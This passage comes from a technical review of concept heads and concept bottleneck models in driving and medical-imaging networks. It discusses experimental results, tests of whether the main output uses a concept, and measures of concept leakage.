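Joint training is now routine in networks that plan a car's path directly from camera images. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of such systems, describes one from Uber's research group whose loss is a perception term plus a weighted planning term. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) adds heads that predict concepts for each point on a proposed path, namely whether it lies on the road and on the route, and whether the car would collide there. The road and route term has a loss weight of 2, and the collision term has a weight of 1.

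Concept heads are usually added to improve the shared features. *UniDrive-WM* (2026) has heads for objects, lanes, traffic state and the motion of other road users, but reports detection results from only one of them and uses the others as additional supervision. The encoder learns from these heads first, and the later training for planning omits their losses, so nothing in that stage directly rewards the planner for using the concepts.

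Training heads together can improve some results and worsen others. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) compares heads trained together with heads trained separately, evaluated on 6,019 validation frames. Joint training raised the average precision for detecting objects from 0.121 to 0.131, and for map elements from 0.004 to 0.012. But a broader detection score, which also grades properties such as an object's position and size, fell from 0.191 to 0.177. According to the paper, competition between the losses is a possible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

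Some driving networks predict reasons for their actions. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) connects the head for reasons to the action outputs, much as Kronenberger and Haselhoff's second wiring connects attributes to the class. It reports the best explanations among the methods it compares, with an overall F1 score of 0.551. If the traffic sign results carry over, such reasons would tend to agree with the action even when the action is wrong. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) reverses the direction, using a concept bottleneck model that predicts a driver's next manoeuvre only from 17 explanations.

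Others leave the network unchanged, as Schwalbe and Schels did in their experiment. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) fits linear probes to networks that answer questions about driving scenes, and compares the probes' accuracy with that of the answers. The comparison distinguishes perceptual failures, in which the network doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can detect, from cognitive failures, in which the probe detects the concept but the network still gives the wrong answer. A concept loss acts directly only on perceptual failures.

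## Concept heads in cancer detection from tissue images

On traffic signs the class determines every concept, so a concept head can succeed by recognizing the class. Microscope images of tissue are a better test, because the size of the cell nuclei can be measured without knowing the diagnosis and can differ considerably between images with the same diagnosis. Graziani and colleagues (2020, revised through 2023) trained concept heads on such measurements. They used data from several hospitals, so they could also test whether the concepts help a network on images from an unfamiliar source.

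### The task and the heads

The main output predicts whether a small image of lymph node or breast tissue contains tumour. Pathologists judge this by looking at the nuclei, because nuclei in a tumour are often more densely packed and vary more in size and appearance. Graziani and colleagues therefore chose three concepts: the area of the nuclei, their count and their contrast. All three are quantities, so each has a linear head with a squared-error loss.

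Another head predicts which hospital the image came from, and its gradient reaches the encoder with the sign reversed to suppress this information. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so a network that relies on the colours of one laboratory may fail on slides from another.

Graziani and colleagues started from a pretrained image network and froze its layers up to the last convolutional one, so the extra losses could change only the later layers. The heads could make information about the nuclei easier to read from those layers, but the frozen layers couldn't learn to detect anything new.

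Concept labels don't require a diagnosis, so the extra heads can also be trained on test images. A hospital could use this to adapt a network to its own slides before anyone has diagnosed them. But the encoder would then have learned from those slides, so the network's score on them would no longer measure how well it performs on slides from a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

### How strong the hospital's signature is

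*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) confirms that the hospital head addresses a real problem. The paper tests ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks meant as a starting point for many tasks on tissue images. All ten strongly represented the hospital of origin, which was easier to predict from their activations than the cancer type or the source of the tissue. A characteristic mistake of classifiers built on these models was to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same hospital.

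*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes this work and reports that the hospital could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models. It also describes a later study of 20 models, which found that none was fully robust. Standardizing the stain colours and then correcting the activations for hospital differences still left a drop in performance between hospitals.

Fine-tuning is another option. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten models and evaluates them on images from 34 hospitals, including the Camelyon collection of lymph node slides. The block tower experiments suggest caution with the reversed gradient in particular, because a head can fail during training even if the layer still contains the information.

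### Tumour detection with and without the heads

Graziani and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC) on external images, where guessing again gives 0.5.

| Training | External AUC |
|---|---|
| No extra heads | 0.868 |
| Area head, all loss weights set to 1 | 0.560 |
| Area head, uncertainty weighting | 0.871 |
| Heads trained on random numbers | 0.879 |
| Count head | 0.890 |

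Out of 1,000 pairs of images, where each pair has one image with tumour and one without, the baseline would rank 868 correctly on average, and the network with the count head would rank 890 correctly. Graziani and colleagues conclude that the extra heads encourage the network to rely on features of the nuclei instead of misleading differences in staining, and that it therefore generalizes better.

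The effect of the area head depended heavily on the loss weight. With all weights set to 1, the network was barely better than guessing. With uncertainty weighting, it did about as well as the baseline. The concept and the images were the same in both cases, so the poor result came from the weighting and is not evidence against nuclei area as a concept. A likely reason is that the gradient of the squared-error loss has no upper limit. If the area loss starts out much larger than the tumour loss, it outweighs the main task in training, as the concept loss did on the block towers when λ was very large.

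Even with suitable weights, the area head added only 0.003 to the AUC, so the evidence for concept heads in these results comes from the count head.

### Heads trained on random numbers

Graziani and colleagues also ran a control that most studies of concept heads lack, replacing the concept labels with random numbers. These numbers are unrelated to the images, so a head can't learn to predict them for new images. The external AUC was still 0.879, which is 0.011 above the baseline. Random labels therefore produced half of the count head's 0.022 gain over the baseline.

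A head trained on random targets does best by predicting their average for every image. Its gradient at the activations is then 2λ(average − c)w, where c is the random number for that image. This gradient points along w for some images and against it for others, and cancels out over the whole training set. The head therefore adds noise to the encoder's updates, which can reduce overfitting. Auxiliary outputs seem to have helped GoogLeNet's successor for a similar reason.

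The other half of the gain may come from the count itself. It could also be partly luck, since a difference of 0.011 is small and training the same network twice rarely gives the same AUC. If the study had only compared networks with and without the head, the whole 0.022 would have seemed to come from the concept. Nearly all the other medical studies below make only that comparison.

### Was the count enforced?

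If the count head did its job, the count should be easier to read from the layer than before. Graziani and colleagues checked this with linear regression and reported R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Predicting the mean every time gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

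The R² for the count was already 0.85 in the baseline, which had no concept head, and rose to 0.88 with the head. This is a modest improvement that makes a typical error about 11% smaller. It is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.81 where its table gives 0.88. If the text is right, R² fell slightly with the head.

The layer represents the count well, which Graziani and colleagues treat as evidence that their network is more transparent. But the baseline's layer represented it nearly as well, so the concept loss contributed little. Apparently, either finding tumours required something like nuclear density or the frozen layers already supplied it. Enforcing a concept adds little when the main task already produces it, so a large improvement on a concept that the baseline represented badly would have been more informative.

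### Two heads that interfere

When Graziani and colleagues combined the count head with the hospital head, R² for the count fell to about −0.63, which means the squared error was about 1.63 times that of predicting the mean for every image.

The layer may still encode the count even though R² is negative. If every prediction were too high by the same amount, about 1.28 standard deviations of the true counts, the mean squared error would be about 1.63 times the variance and R² would be about −0.63. Subtracting that amount would then make every prediction correct. Fitting a new probe on images from the same source would show whether the information is gone or has only shifted.

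The conflict is plausible. If slides from one hospital tend to have more nuclei per image than slides from another, the count partly reveals the hospital. The count head then trains the encoder to represent information that the hospital head trains it to remove, and there may be no weighting that satisfies both objectives. An engineer who wants to promote one concept and suppress another should first check how strongly the two are related in the training data.

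Either way, anyone who relies on a concept being readable has to test whether it still is whenever the set of heads changes, because a good AUC on the main task doesn't guarantee that.

### One concept at a time in mammograms and lung scans

In *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task*, Shimaya (2026) trained a separate network for each concept, so whether each one helps can be tested separately. The networks detect malignant masses in mammograms. Beside the main output, each network has a head that predicts one of four concepts: the mass's shape, its margin, whether the tissue around it is distorted, or the radiologist's overall assessment on a standard scale of suspicion.

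The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the network finds more malignant masses with fewer false alarms. Without a concept head, it was 60.5. The last two columns, calculated from Shimaya's confusion matrices, compare each head's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common category.

| Concept | Average precision | Change | Head's accuracy | Most common category |
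|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 59.2 | −1.3 | 45% | 38% |
| Margin | 63.2 | +2.7 | 41% | 27% |
| Distortion | 62.3 | +1.8 | 94% | 92% |
| Assessment | 62.4 | +1.9 | 61% | 49% |

Shimaya suggests that shape didn't help because it correlates only weakly with malignancy in mammograms. The shape head had learned something, so the lack of improvement wasn't simply due to a useless head.

The distortion head's benefit is harder to explain. The head found only 7 of the 23 distorted masses and classified nearly everything as normal, yet detection improved almost as much as with the assessment head. The assessment records how suspicious the radiologist found the mass, so it is nearly a copy of the main label. Since a head that mostly failed to detect its concept helped almost as much, part of the benefit may have little to do with the concept. Given the result of Graziani and colleagues, a head that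 predicts random numbers would be a useful comparison here too.

The gains also depend on the measure. When limited to one false alarm per ten images, the network without a concept head found 52.1% of malignant masses. None of the four heads improved this figure on its own, and the shape head lowered it to 48.6%. A network with the margin, distortion and assessment heads together found 56.2% and had an average precision of 64.6.

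The results were just as mixed on lung scans, where the task is to find highly suspicious nodules (small round growths). Average precision was 56.6 without a concept head. It rose to 58.1 with a head for spiculation (spikes radiating from the nodule's edge) and to 57.4 with a head for either lobulation (a scalloped outline) or texture. It fell to 55.6 with calcification and to 54.9 with margin, the concept that had helped most in mammograms. A concept that helps with one kind of image may therefore hurt with another, although some differences of this size could be due to chance.

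Shimaya also tried feeding the predicted concepts into the main output, as Kronenberger and Haselhoff did in the version of their sign classifier that reached 98%. On the mammograms, this gave lower average precision than separate heads in four of five cases. With the three concepts together, average precision was 61.1 instead of 64.6. This is further reason to doubt that the large improvement on traffic signs came from the attributes.

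### Lung nodules and the problem of the fair baseline

Several studies use the same public collection of lung scans, in which up to four radiologists rated each nodule's appearance and how likely it was to be malignant. The malignancy labels come from the radiologists' ratings, not from biopsies. Because the same people judged the concepts and the main label from the same images, the two are likely to be related even where the biology is uncertain.

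In *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2018) trained a network with five concept branches. The AUC for malignancy rose from 0.847 to 0.856. The improvement was small but appeared in all four test sets, ranging from 0.006 to 0.012. The share of malignant nodules the network found rose from 66.8% to 70.5%, with no increase in false alarms.

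The network learned some concepts much better than others. Subtlety means how little a nodule stands out from its surroundings. The third column is again the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Concept | Accuracy | Most common answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 90.8% | 88.3% | 0.930 |
| Texture | 83.4% | 87.8% | 0.850 |
| Margin | 72.5% | 61.4% | 0.776 |
| Subtlety | 71.9% | 63.1% | 0.803 |
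| Sphericity | 55.2% | 54.2% | 0.568 |

For texture, the accuracy is lower than always guessing the more common answer would give. This is a minor fault, because Shen and colleagues weighted the loss to count errors on the rarer answer more heavily, and the AUC shows that the network could tell solid nodules from others fairly well. The network failed on sphericity, where it scored barely above chance by every measure.

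In this network, the malignancy output takes input from the concept branches as well as the shared layers. The baseline has no concept branches and therefore fewer parameters, and the gain of 0.009 could come from this difference in size. Shen and colleagues also didn't fit probes to the baseline, so we know how accurate the concept branches became, but not whether training on the concepts made them easier to read from the network.

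*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison. Two linear heads predict spiculation and lobulation from a shared layer of 64 units, and the malignancy output doesn't take their predictions as input. The heads add only 130 parameters to a network of 69,729, so the extra size can't explain a difference in results.

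The AUC for malignancy hardly differed, at 0.552 without the heads and 0.558 with them, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.087 to 0.090. The heads reached an AUC of 0.546 for spiculation and 0.480 for lobulation. This is a weak test of concept heads, because neither the main output nor the heads learned much in five passes through the training data. The choice of concepts may also have hurt the results. Shen and colleagues had left out exactly these two because they are labeled inconsistently in part of the collection.

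A third study comes closer to separating the effect of the concept labels from that of the architecture. Gallée, Beer and Götz (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, compute a separate vector for each of eight concepts and predict malignancy from these vectors. When they trained the network without the concept labels, the share of malignancy predictions within one point of the radiologists' five-point rating fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. This version still predicted malignancy from eight separate vectors, so the labels seem to add about one percentage point.

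I would not give that point too much weight, because results varied across the five test splits, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points with the labels and 2.5 without. Concept predictions were within one point of the rating in 90.8% to 99.8% of cases, but this is a lenient standard, since always answering 3 would count as correct for any rating from 2 to 4. The network also learned to outline the nodule, and when Gallée and colleagues removed that task, the main score rose to 95.6%, which suggests that extra supervision can lower performance even when its medical meaning is obvious.

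### When the concepts define the diagnosis

The largest gain among these studies was in classifying glioma, a kind of brain tumour, from tissue images. Doctors classify gliomas by how the tissue looks under a microscope and by certain molecular markers. *Joint Modelling Histology and Molecular Markers for Cancer Classification* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict both along with the diagnosis. Accuracy was 78.6% with the two extra tasks and 67.8% without them. On an external dataset, it was 98.1% with them and 92.6% without.

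On the internal data, accuracy was 69.1% with the marker task alone and 68.1% with the histology task alone, so nearly all of the gain required both. This makes sense if the diagnosis depends on the combination of markers and histology. Predicting the point of failure helped on the block towers for a similar reason.

But the internal AUC rose only from 87.1 to 88.7 out of 100. AUC depends on how well the network ranks the cases, while accuracy also depends on where it sets the boundary between classes. Most of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from a better-placed boundary and not from a layer that distinguishes the tumours much better.

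*CARE-X* (2026), a model that answers questions about chest X-rays in text, provides evidence that extra heads can improve the shared layers. Its developers trained the same network with and without heads for classifying and locating abnormalities. They ignored the heads when testing, so the heads could not contribute to the answers directly, but the version trained with them still gave better text answers. However, the heads predicted much the same things as the text, so they resemble GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers more than heads for separate concepts.

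### Training on a concept's direction instead of a head

Concept heads also compete with methods that need fewer labels. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, studied diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease whose early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels. They pasted patches containing lesions onto pictures of healthy eyes, and healthy patches onto others, to get 128 pairs that differ mainly in the concept. They then fitted a linear classifier to the activations of these images to get the concept embedding.

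Instead of asking a head to predict the concept for each training image, they add the following term to the loss:

1 − cosine(z, projection of z onto the concept directions)

The term is zero when the activations lie entirely within the space spanned by the concept directions. With one concept, that space is a line through the origin. The activations for an image with microaneurysms can lie on one side of the origin and those for an image without them on the other, with the term zero for both. The term discourages the layer from representing anything other than the concepts. A linear concept head doesn't do this, because it pushes activations only along w.

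To test this, Corbetta and colleagues added artificial markers that matched the diagnosis in the training images, then swapped the markers between classes in the test images. They report that their method was more robust than two kinds of concept head, one on the final features and one on the same intermediate layer as their own loss term. This fits the difference in the losses, since a concept head's loss does not penalize the network for using a marker.

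The result depended on the weight of the new term. Tuning the weight on images that contained the same markers as the training set hardly improved robustness, because it favoured networks that exploited the markers. Improving robustness required a much larger weight, 100, taken from an experiment with simple drawn shapes. Tuning a concept head's λ on images from the hospital that supplied the training data has the same problem.

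On real images without artificial markers, the benefit was slight. Accuracy, with both classes counted equally, rose from an average of 57.2% to 58.3% on five unfamiliar collections but fell from 96.8% to 94.7% on images from the original collection.

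## Tests of whether the main output uses the concept

Most of the experiments so far measured how accurately a network predicts a concept and how well it does its main task. Neither measurement shows whether the main output depends on the concept. In a layer with two units, for example, one unit could encode the concept while the main output depends only on the other.

### A concept that the decoder ignores

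Let the first unit, z₁, be +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Let the second, z₂, be +1 if the correct main answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The concept head computes the score 6z₁ and the decoder computes 6z₂. Each gives its correct answer a probability of 0.998 on every input, so both losses are about 0.002.

Changing z₁ from +1 to −1 on an input with the concept lowers the head's probability for the concept from 0.998 to 0.002, but the main output stays exactly the same. The layer represents the concept almost perfectly, but the decoder doesn't use it. A new probe would succeed on this layer too, so the test for enforcement recommended earlier can't detect the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic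 Interpretability* (2025) advises researchers to treat a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses.

Here, a network "uses" a concept if changing the concept's represented value inside the network would change the main output. The concept need not cause the answer in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it, and a network can still rely on it.

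### When the decoder has a reason to use it

Suppose we train a new decoder on this layer, starting from zero weights, and "yes" is the right answer for half the images. If the concept is unrelated to the answer, the average first update with a step size of 1 gives the decoder the weights (0, 0.5), so z₁ has no effect on its output from the start. If the concept and the answer agree in 90% of the images, the first update gives (0.4, 0.5). Switching off the concept in a "yes" image then lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.71 to 0.52. Further training gradually shifts the weight towards z₂, because only z₂ matches the answer in the other 10% of images.

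The decoder is likely to keep using z₁ if the concept carries information about the answer that the rest of the layer lacks. The point of failure probably carried such information on the block towers, where promoting it greatly improved the main output. A decoder may also keep using a concept that agrees with the answer throughout the training data, since training favours one signal over the other only because of their size.

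A network is likely to represent the concept without using it for the main output when the layer is wide and the network can already do its main task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks encode properties that their task doesn't require. A probe could recover a property well above chance even when the researchers had distributed it at random. In smaller networks the probes did worse while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, so the main task evidently didn't need what the probes had found. If networks encode unneeded properties without being trained to, a concept loss can easily add another property that the main output doesn't use.

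### The derivative along the concept embedding

The cheapest test asks how the main output would respond to a small step along the concept embedding w. If g(z) is the decoder's score for an answer, the response is

(gradient of g at z) · w / (length of w)

In the two-unit example, the gradient is (0, 6) and w is (6, 0), so the derivative is zero, as it should be. Kim and colleagues based their method for concept activation vectors on this derivative. For each class, they calculate the share of its images for which the derivative is positive.

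The result depends on how accurately w represents the concept. Suppose we fit a head on images in which concept and answer agree 90% of the time, and stop after one update from zero weights. As in the earlier example of correlated concepts, w is then (0.5, 0.4), and the derivative is 3.7. The decoder still reads only z₂, but the test wrongly suggests that it uses the concept, because w points partly towards the answer.

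A derivative can also miss a concept that the decoder uses, because it measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a decoder adds ReLU(z₁ − 0.5) to its score. At z₁ = −1, this term is zero and stays zero after a small change, so the derivative is zero. But changing z₁ to +1 raises the score by 0.5.

### Removing the concept

Another test deletes the direction w from the activations and measures how much worse the main output becomes. The new activations are

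z′ = z − (w · z / w · w) w

If the direction w is removed from a network's activations, a linear head with weights w and no bias gives every input the same score. Several methods extend this, for instance by fitting a new classifier after each deletion and removing its direction too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment that removed features such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. Features that a classifier could decode accurately didn't always matter much to the model's main task.

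Removal has the same weakness as the derivative if w is slightly wrong. With w = (0.5, 0.4), removal changes activations of (1, 1) to (−0.10, 0.12). The decoder never used z₁, but its score falls from 6 to 0.7 and its loss rises from 0.002 to 0.39, because the removal also deleted information it needs for its answer.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires edits to be selective and compares each one with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. These comparisons show whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. They can't correct a direction that mixes the concept with the answer. To correct it, we need a head fitted to examples in which the concept and the answer vary independently, such as the artificial traffic signs described earlier, or to pairs of pictures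 that differ only in the concept.

### Changing the concept in a finished network

An intervention replaces the concept's represented value with another value instead of deleting it. This is easy in a concept bottleneck model, which has one unit per concept. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to do it in an ordinary network. They had in mind doctors who might want to tell an X-ray classifier what they see in the image and get a revised prediction.

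Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a probe that predicts the concepts from the activations z, using a set of images with concept labels.
2. Find the activations z′ that are closest to z among those for which the probe gives the desired concept values.
3. Run the decoder on z′ and compare its output with the original.

The linear probe used as an example in the background section had weights (2, −1) and bias −2. It gave activations (1, 2) a score of −2, or a probability of 0.12. Suppose we want a score of 3, or a probability of 0.95. For a linear probe, the nearest activations with score s′ are

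z′ = z + ((s′ − s) / (w · w)) w

Here s′ − s and w · w are both 5, so z′ = (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (3, 1). The decoder then computes its output from (3, 1). In the two-unit layer with w = (6, 0), the same procedure would change only z₁, and the main output would correctly stay the same.

In practice, Laguna and colleagues don't require an exact match. They minimize

κ · (probe's loss for the desired concept values) + (distance between z and z′)

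where a larger κ means a stronger edit. They call the effectiveness of interventions "intervenability" and define it as the average main loss before the edit minus the average main loss after it. In their experiments the new values are the true ones, so a network that uses the concepts properly should make fewer mistakes after the edit.

### What a concept loss did to interventions

One baseline in this study is close to single concept enforcement. Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network on the sum of the main loss and a concept loss, with a loss weight of 1. They measured how well each network represented the concepts by fitting a logistic regression to its activations. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for the concepts and for the main output, without any intervention.

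| Data | Concepts, before | Concepts, after | Main output, before | Main output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.686 | 0.687 |
| Animal photographs | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Small photographs of ten classes | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.879 | 0.870 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.789 | 0.785 |

The synthetic data are the most informative. Each example has 1,500 input numbers and 30 yes/no concepts, and the right answer depends on the input only through these concepts. The concept loss made the concepts clearly easier to read, but the main output didn't improve, even though better information about the concepts should have helped.

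Laguna and colleagues also created a version with incomplete concepts, in which the answer depends on 120 properties but only 30 have labels. Correcting the concepts in this version improved the untuned network's main output. They report that interventions were "less effective or harmful" in networks fine-tuned by two other methods, one that used the concept loss and one that gave the decoder the concept labels as additional inputs. They describe both methods' results together, so it isn't clear which did harm and which only helped less.

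The results fit the explanation that the concept loss created a representation the decoder doesn't use, but the interventions may also have had less effect because the edits were smaller. The nearest edit that changes the probe's score from s to s′ has length |s′ − s| divided by the length of the probe's weight vector w, so larger weights make the edit smaller. Suppose the decoder's score is z₁. If the probe's weights are (1, 0), raising the probe's score by 4 raises z₁, and therefore the decoder's score, by 4. If the weights are (2, 0), the same increase in the probe's score raises the decoder's score by only 2, even though the decoder uses z₁ equally in both cases. A concept loss can strengthen the embedding in this way, so that a smaller edit produces the same change in the probe's score. Comparing edits of equal length in the two networks would help to distinguish between the explanations.

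There may also be fewer concept errors to correct. Laguna and colleagues note that if a layer already represents the concepts almost perfectly, supplying their true values shouldn't change the main loss much. This can't explain much of the synthetic result, since an AUC of 0.784 leaves many errors.

The experiment also adds the concept loss late. The synthetic network first learned its main task from 30,000 examples without concept labels, and was then fine-tuned on only the 10,000 examples of the validation set. By then the decoder had already learned which features to use, and the concept loss had less data. A network trained with concept heads from the start might use the concepts more. The result is still a reason for caution, because adding heads to a finished network is common and takes little compute.

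### Training the decoder to respond

Laguna and colleagues' own method trains the network directly for interventions. It edits the activations of each training example so that a random half of the concepts take their true values, then trains the decoder to give the right main answer from the edited activations. The encoder doesn't change, whereas the gradient of a concept loss reaches the encoder but not the decoder.

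On the synthetic data in which the concepts determine the answer, interventions became about as effective as in a concept bottleneck model. They still had a clear effect when the method used only 0.5% of the validation set, or 50 examples. The encoder was unchanged, so the concepts were no easier to read than before, at an AUC of 0.716, but the decoder had learned to use the information already there.

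The difference was larger on the chest X-rays. The main output predicts whether the image shows any finding, and the concepts are 13 more specific labels such as fracture and pneumonia. Correcting these labels didn't help the untuned network, even though they should nearly determine the answer. After the network was trained for interventions, correcting them helped more than it did in the bottleneck model. The main output's AUC without interventions also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808.

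These results depend on how one edits the activations. On the synthetic data, edits with κ = 0.2 stayed close to the original activations, but many edits with κ = 0.4 fell outside the range the network normally produces. The main experiments used 0.8. A decoder's response to such unusual activations may reveal little about how it works on ordinary images. The choice of distance also affected the results on the animal photographs, where edits that minimized Euclidean distance improved the untuned network, while edits that minimized the angle between z and z′ made it slightly worse. Anyone claiming that a network uses a concept should therefore try several kinds of edit.

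Laguna and colleagues point out that a well-trained network shouldn't rely on concepts that don't help to predict the answer, so a lack of response isn't always a fault.

### Why Koh and colleagues set their multitask network aside

The best-known comparison between concept heads and bottlenecks did not extend to interventions. Koh and colleagues trained a "multitask" network with a concept loss on its last layer and tried several loss weights. The concept loss helped a little in both tasks. On bird species, the multitask network had the lowest error of all their networks. On the knee X-rays, its error was 0.425, compared with 0.441 for the standard network and 0.418 for the best bottleneck models.

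Koh and colleagues didn't test whether the multitask network uses its concepts, because changing the concept head's output can't change the main answer. The decoder may still use the activations that the head reads.

The lower error also doesn't show whether the main output uses the concept. An extra loss can improve the encoder without the decoder using the concept, as the experiment with random labels on tissue images suggested. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels, so predicting the attributes is partly another way of predicting the species, which may also explain the lower error for the birds.

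They also considered networks whose main output receives both the predicted concepts and the input, like the traffic sign classifiers that took attributes as an extra input. Changing a predicted concept does affect the answer in such a network, but the input may also carry that concept to the output directly, so one can't change the concept in isolation.

### Leakage through predicted concepts

Even in a concept bottleneck model, where the main output can only use the predicted concepts, the decoder can use a concept's unit without using the concept. This is possible because each predicted concept is a number, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a network gives "bone spur" a probability of 0.95 in severe cases and 0.85 in mild ones, whenever a spur is present. Every prediction is right when rounded to yes or no, but the decoder can still tell severe cases from mild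 ones by checking whether the number is above 0.9, which is the leakage mentioned earlier.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can contain information about the main task that the true concept values don't. The main task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values couldn't help with the main task. They trained the concept predictor first, without the main task, and then trained a decoder to predict odd or even from its outputs. The decoder was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The concept scores depend on how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, so they contain some information about which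 digit it is.

Training both parts together can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes/no concepts but gave the network labels for only two. The answer was "yes" if at least two of the three were present. If the two labeled concepts agree, they determine the answer, and if they differ, the answer depends on the third. The best possible AUC from the two true labels is therefore 0.875, and a network trained on those labels achieved it. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept units also predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, so the network had encoded information about the missing concept in the units for the other two.

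The knee X-rays show the same effect on real data. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the bottleneck to a single concept, for each of the ten concepts in turn. A decoder given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models, which had only a prediction of that concept, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single unit carried most of the model's information about the grade. Models whose two parts were trained independently had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, close to those from the true values.

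### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Researchers usually test concept bottleneck models on CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the models' accuracy the concepts can explain. They trained classifiers to name the species from each image's true attribute labels. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. The gap is large, although 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the labels are noisy (a single person annotated each image) and a network may detect more than the labels record.

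The concept embedding model, a popular variant, represents each concept with a vector and computes its answer from the vectors instead of the concept scores. (Its name doesn't refer to concept embeddings as defined in this report.) Part of its extra accuracy comes from information that bypasses the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues trained it on separate attribute labels for each image, it named the species correctly in 67.5% of cases, but a linear classifier given only its concept scores did so in 52.2%. For an ordinary bottleneck model, the figures were 58.2% and 57.2%, so its accuracy depended little on information that bypassed the scores.

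But the concept scores can contain information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained networks on the concepts alone, then fitted a linear classifier to their concept scores. The classifier identified the species 72% of the time when the network saw the whole image, and 43% when each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The smaller patches also made some concepts harder to recognize, and concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. Still, a score for "red wing" evidently contains much that isn't in any small patch of wing. Adding the main task's loss to the small-patch network put more information about the species into the scores but made them less accurate for the concepts. Species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

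They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so inspecting the concept scores would have given little sign that the prediction had changed.

### Measuring leakage

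Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score for leakage. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the answer y, and I(c; y) the amount by which knowing c reduces it, both in bits. With c as the true concept and ĉ as the network's prediction, the score is

I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common answers, so H(y) is 1 bit. A true concept that agrees with the answer 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits about it. If the predicted concept reveals the answer with 95% accuracy, it carries 0.71 bits, and the score is 0.43.

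Their experiments show why ordinary accuracy isn't enough. On simple synthetic images of shapes, they compared two jointly trained bottleneck models with loss weights of 0.1 and 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model still did as well as a decoder trained on the true concepts, but the second was 67 percentage points worse. Its decoder had learned to use something other than the concepts, so it could not use the correct values. Koh and colleagues had seen a milder form of this on the X-rays, where correcting the concepts slightly increased the error of a model with a loss weight of 0.01.

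Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the damage done by interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising the loss weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high weights harmed performance on the main task. Leakage also increased when the labelled concepts weren't enough to determine the answer, and when the decoder was too simple to compute the answer from them.

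In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much information the predicted concepts add about the answer once all the true concepts are known. This avoids counting information as leaked when another concept legitimately supplies it. They estimate this quantity by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their losses. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where the estimate was sometimes negative, although the true quantity cannot be.

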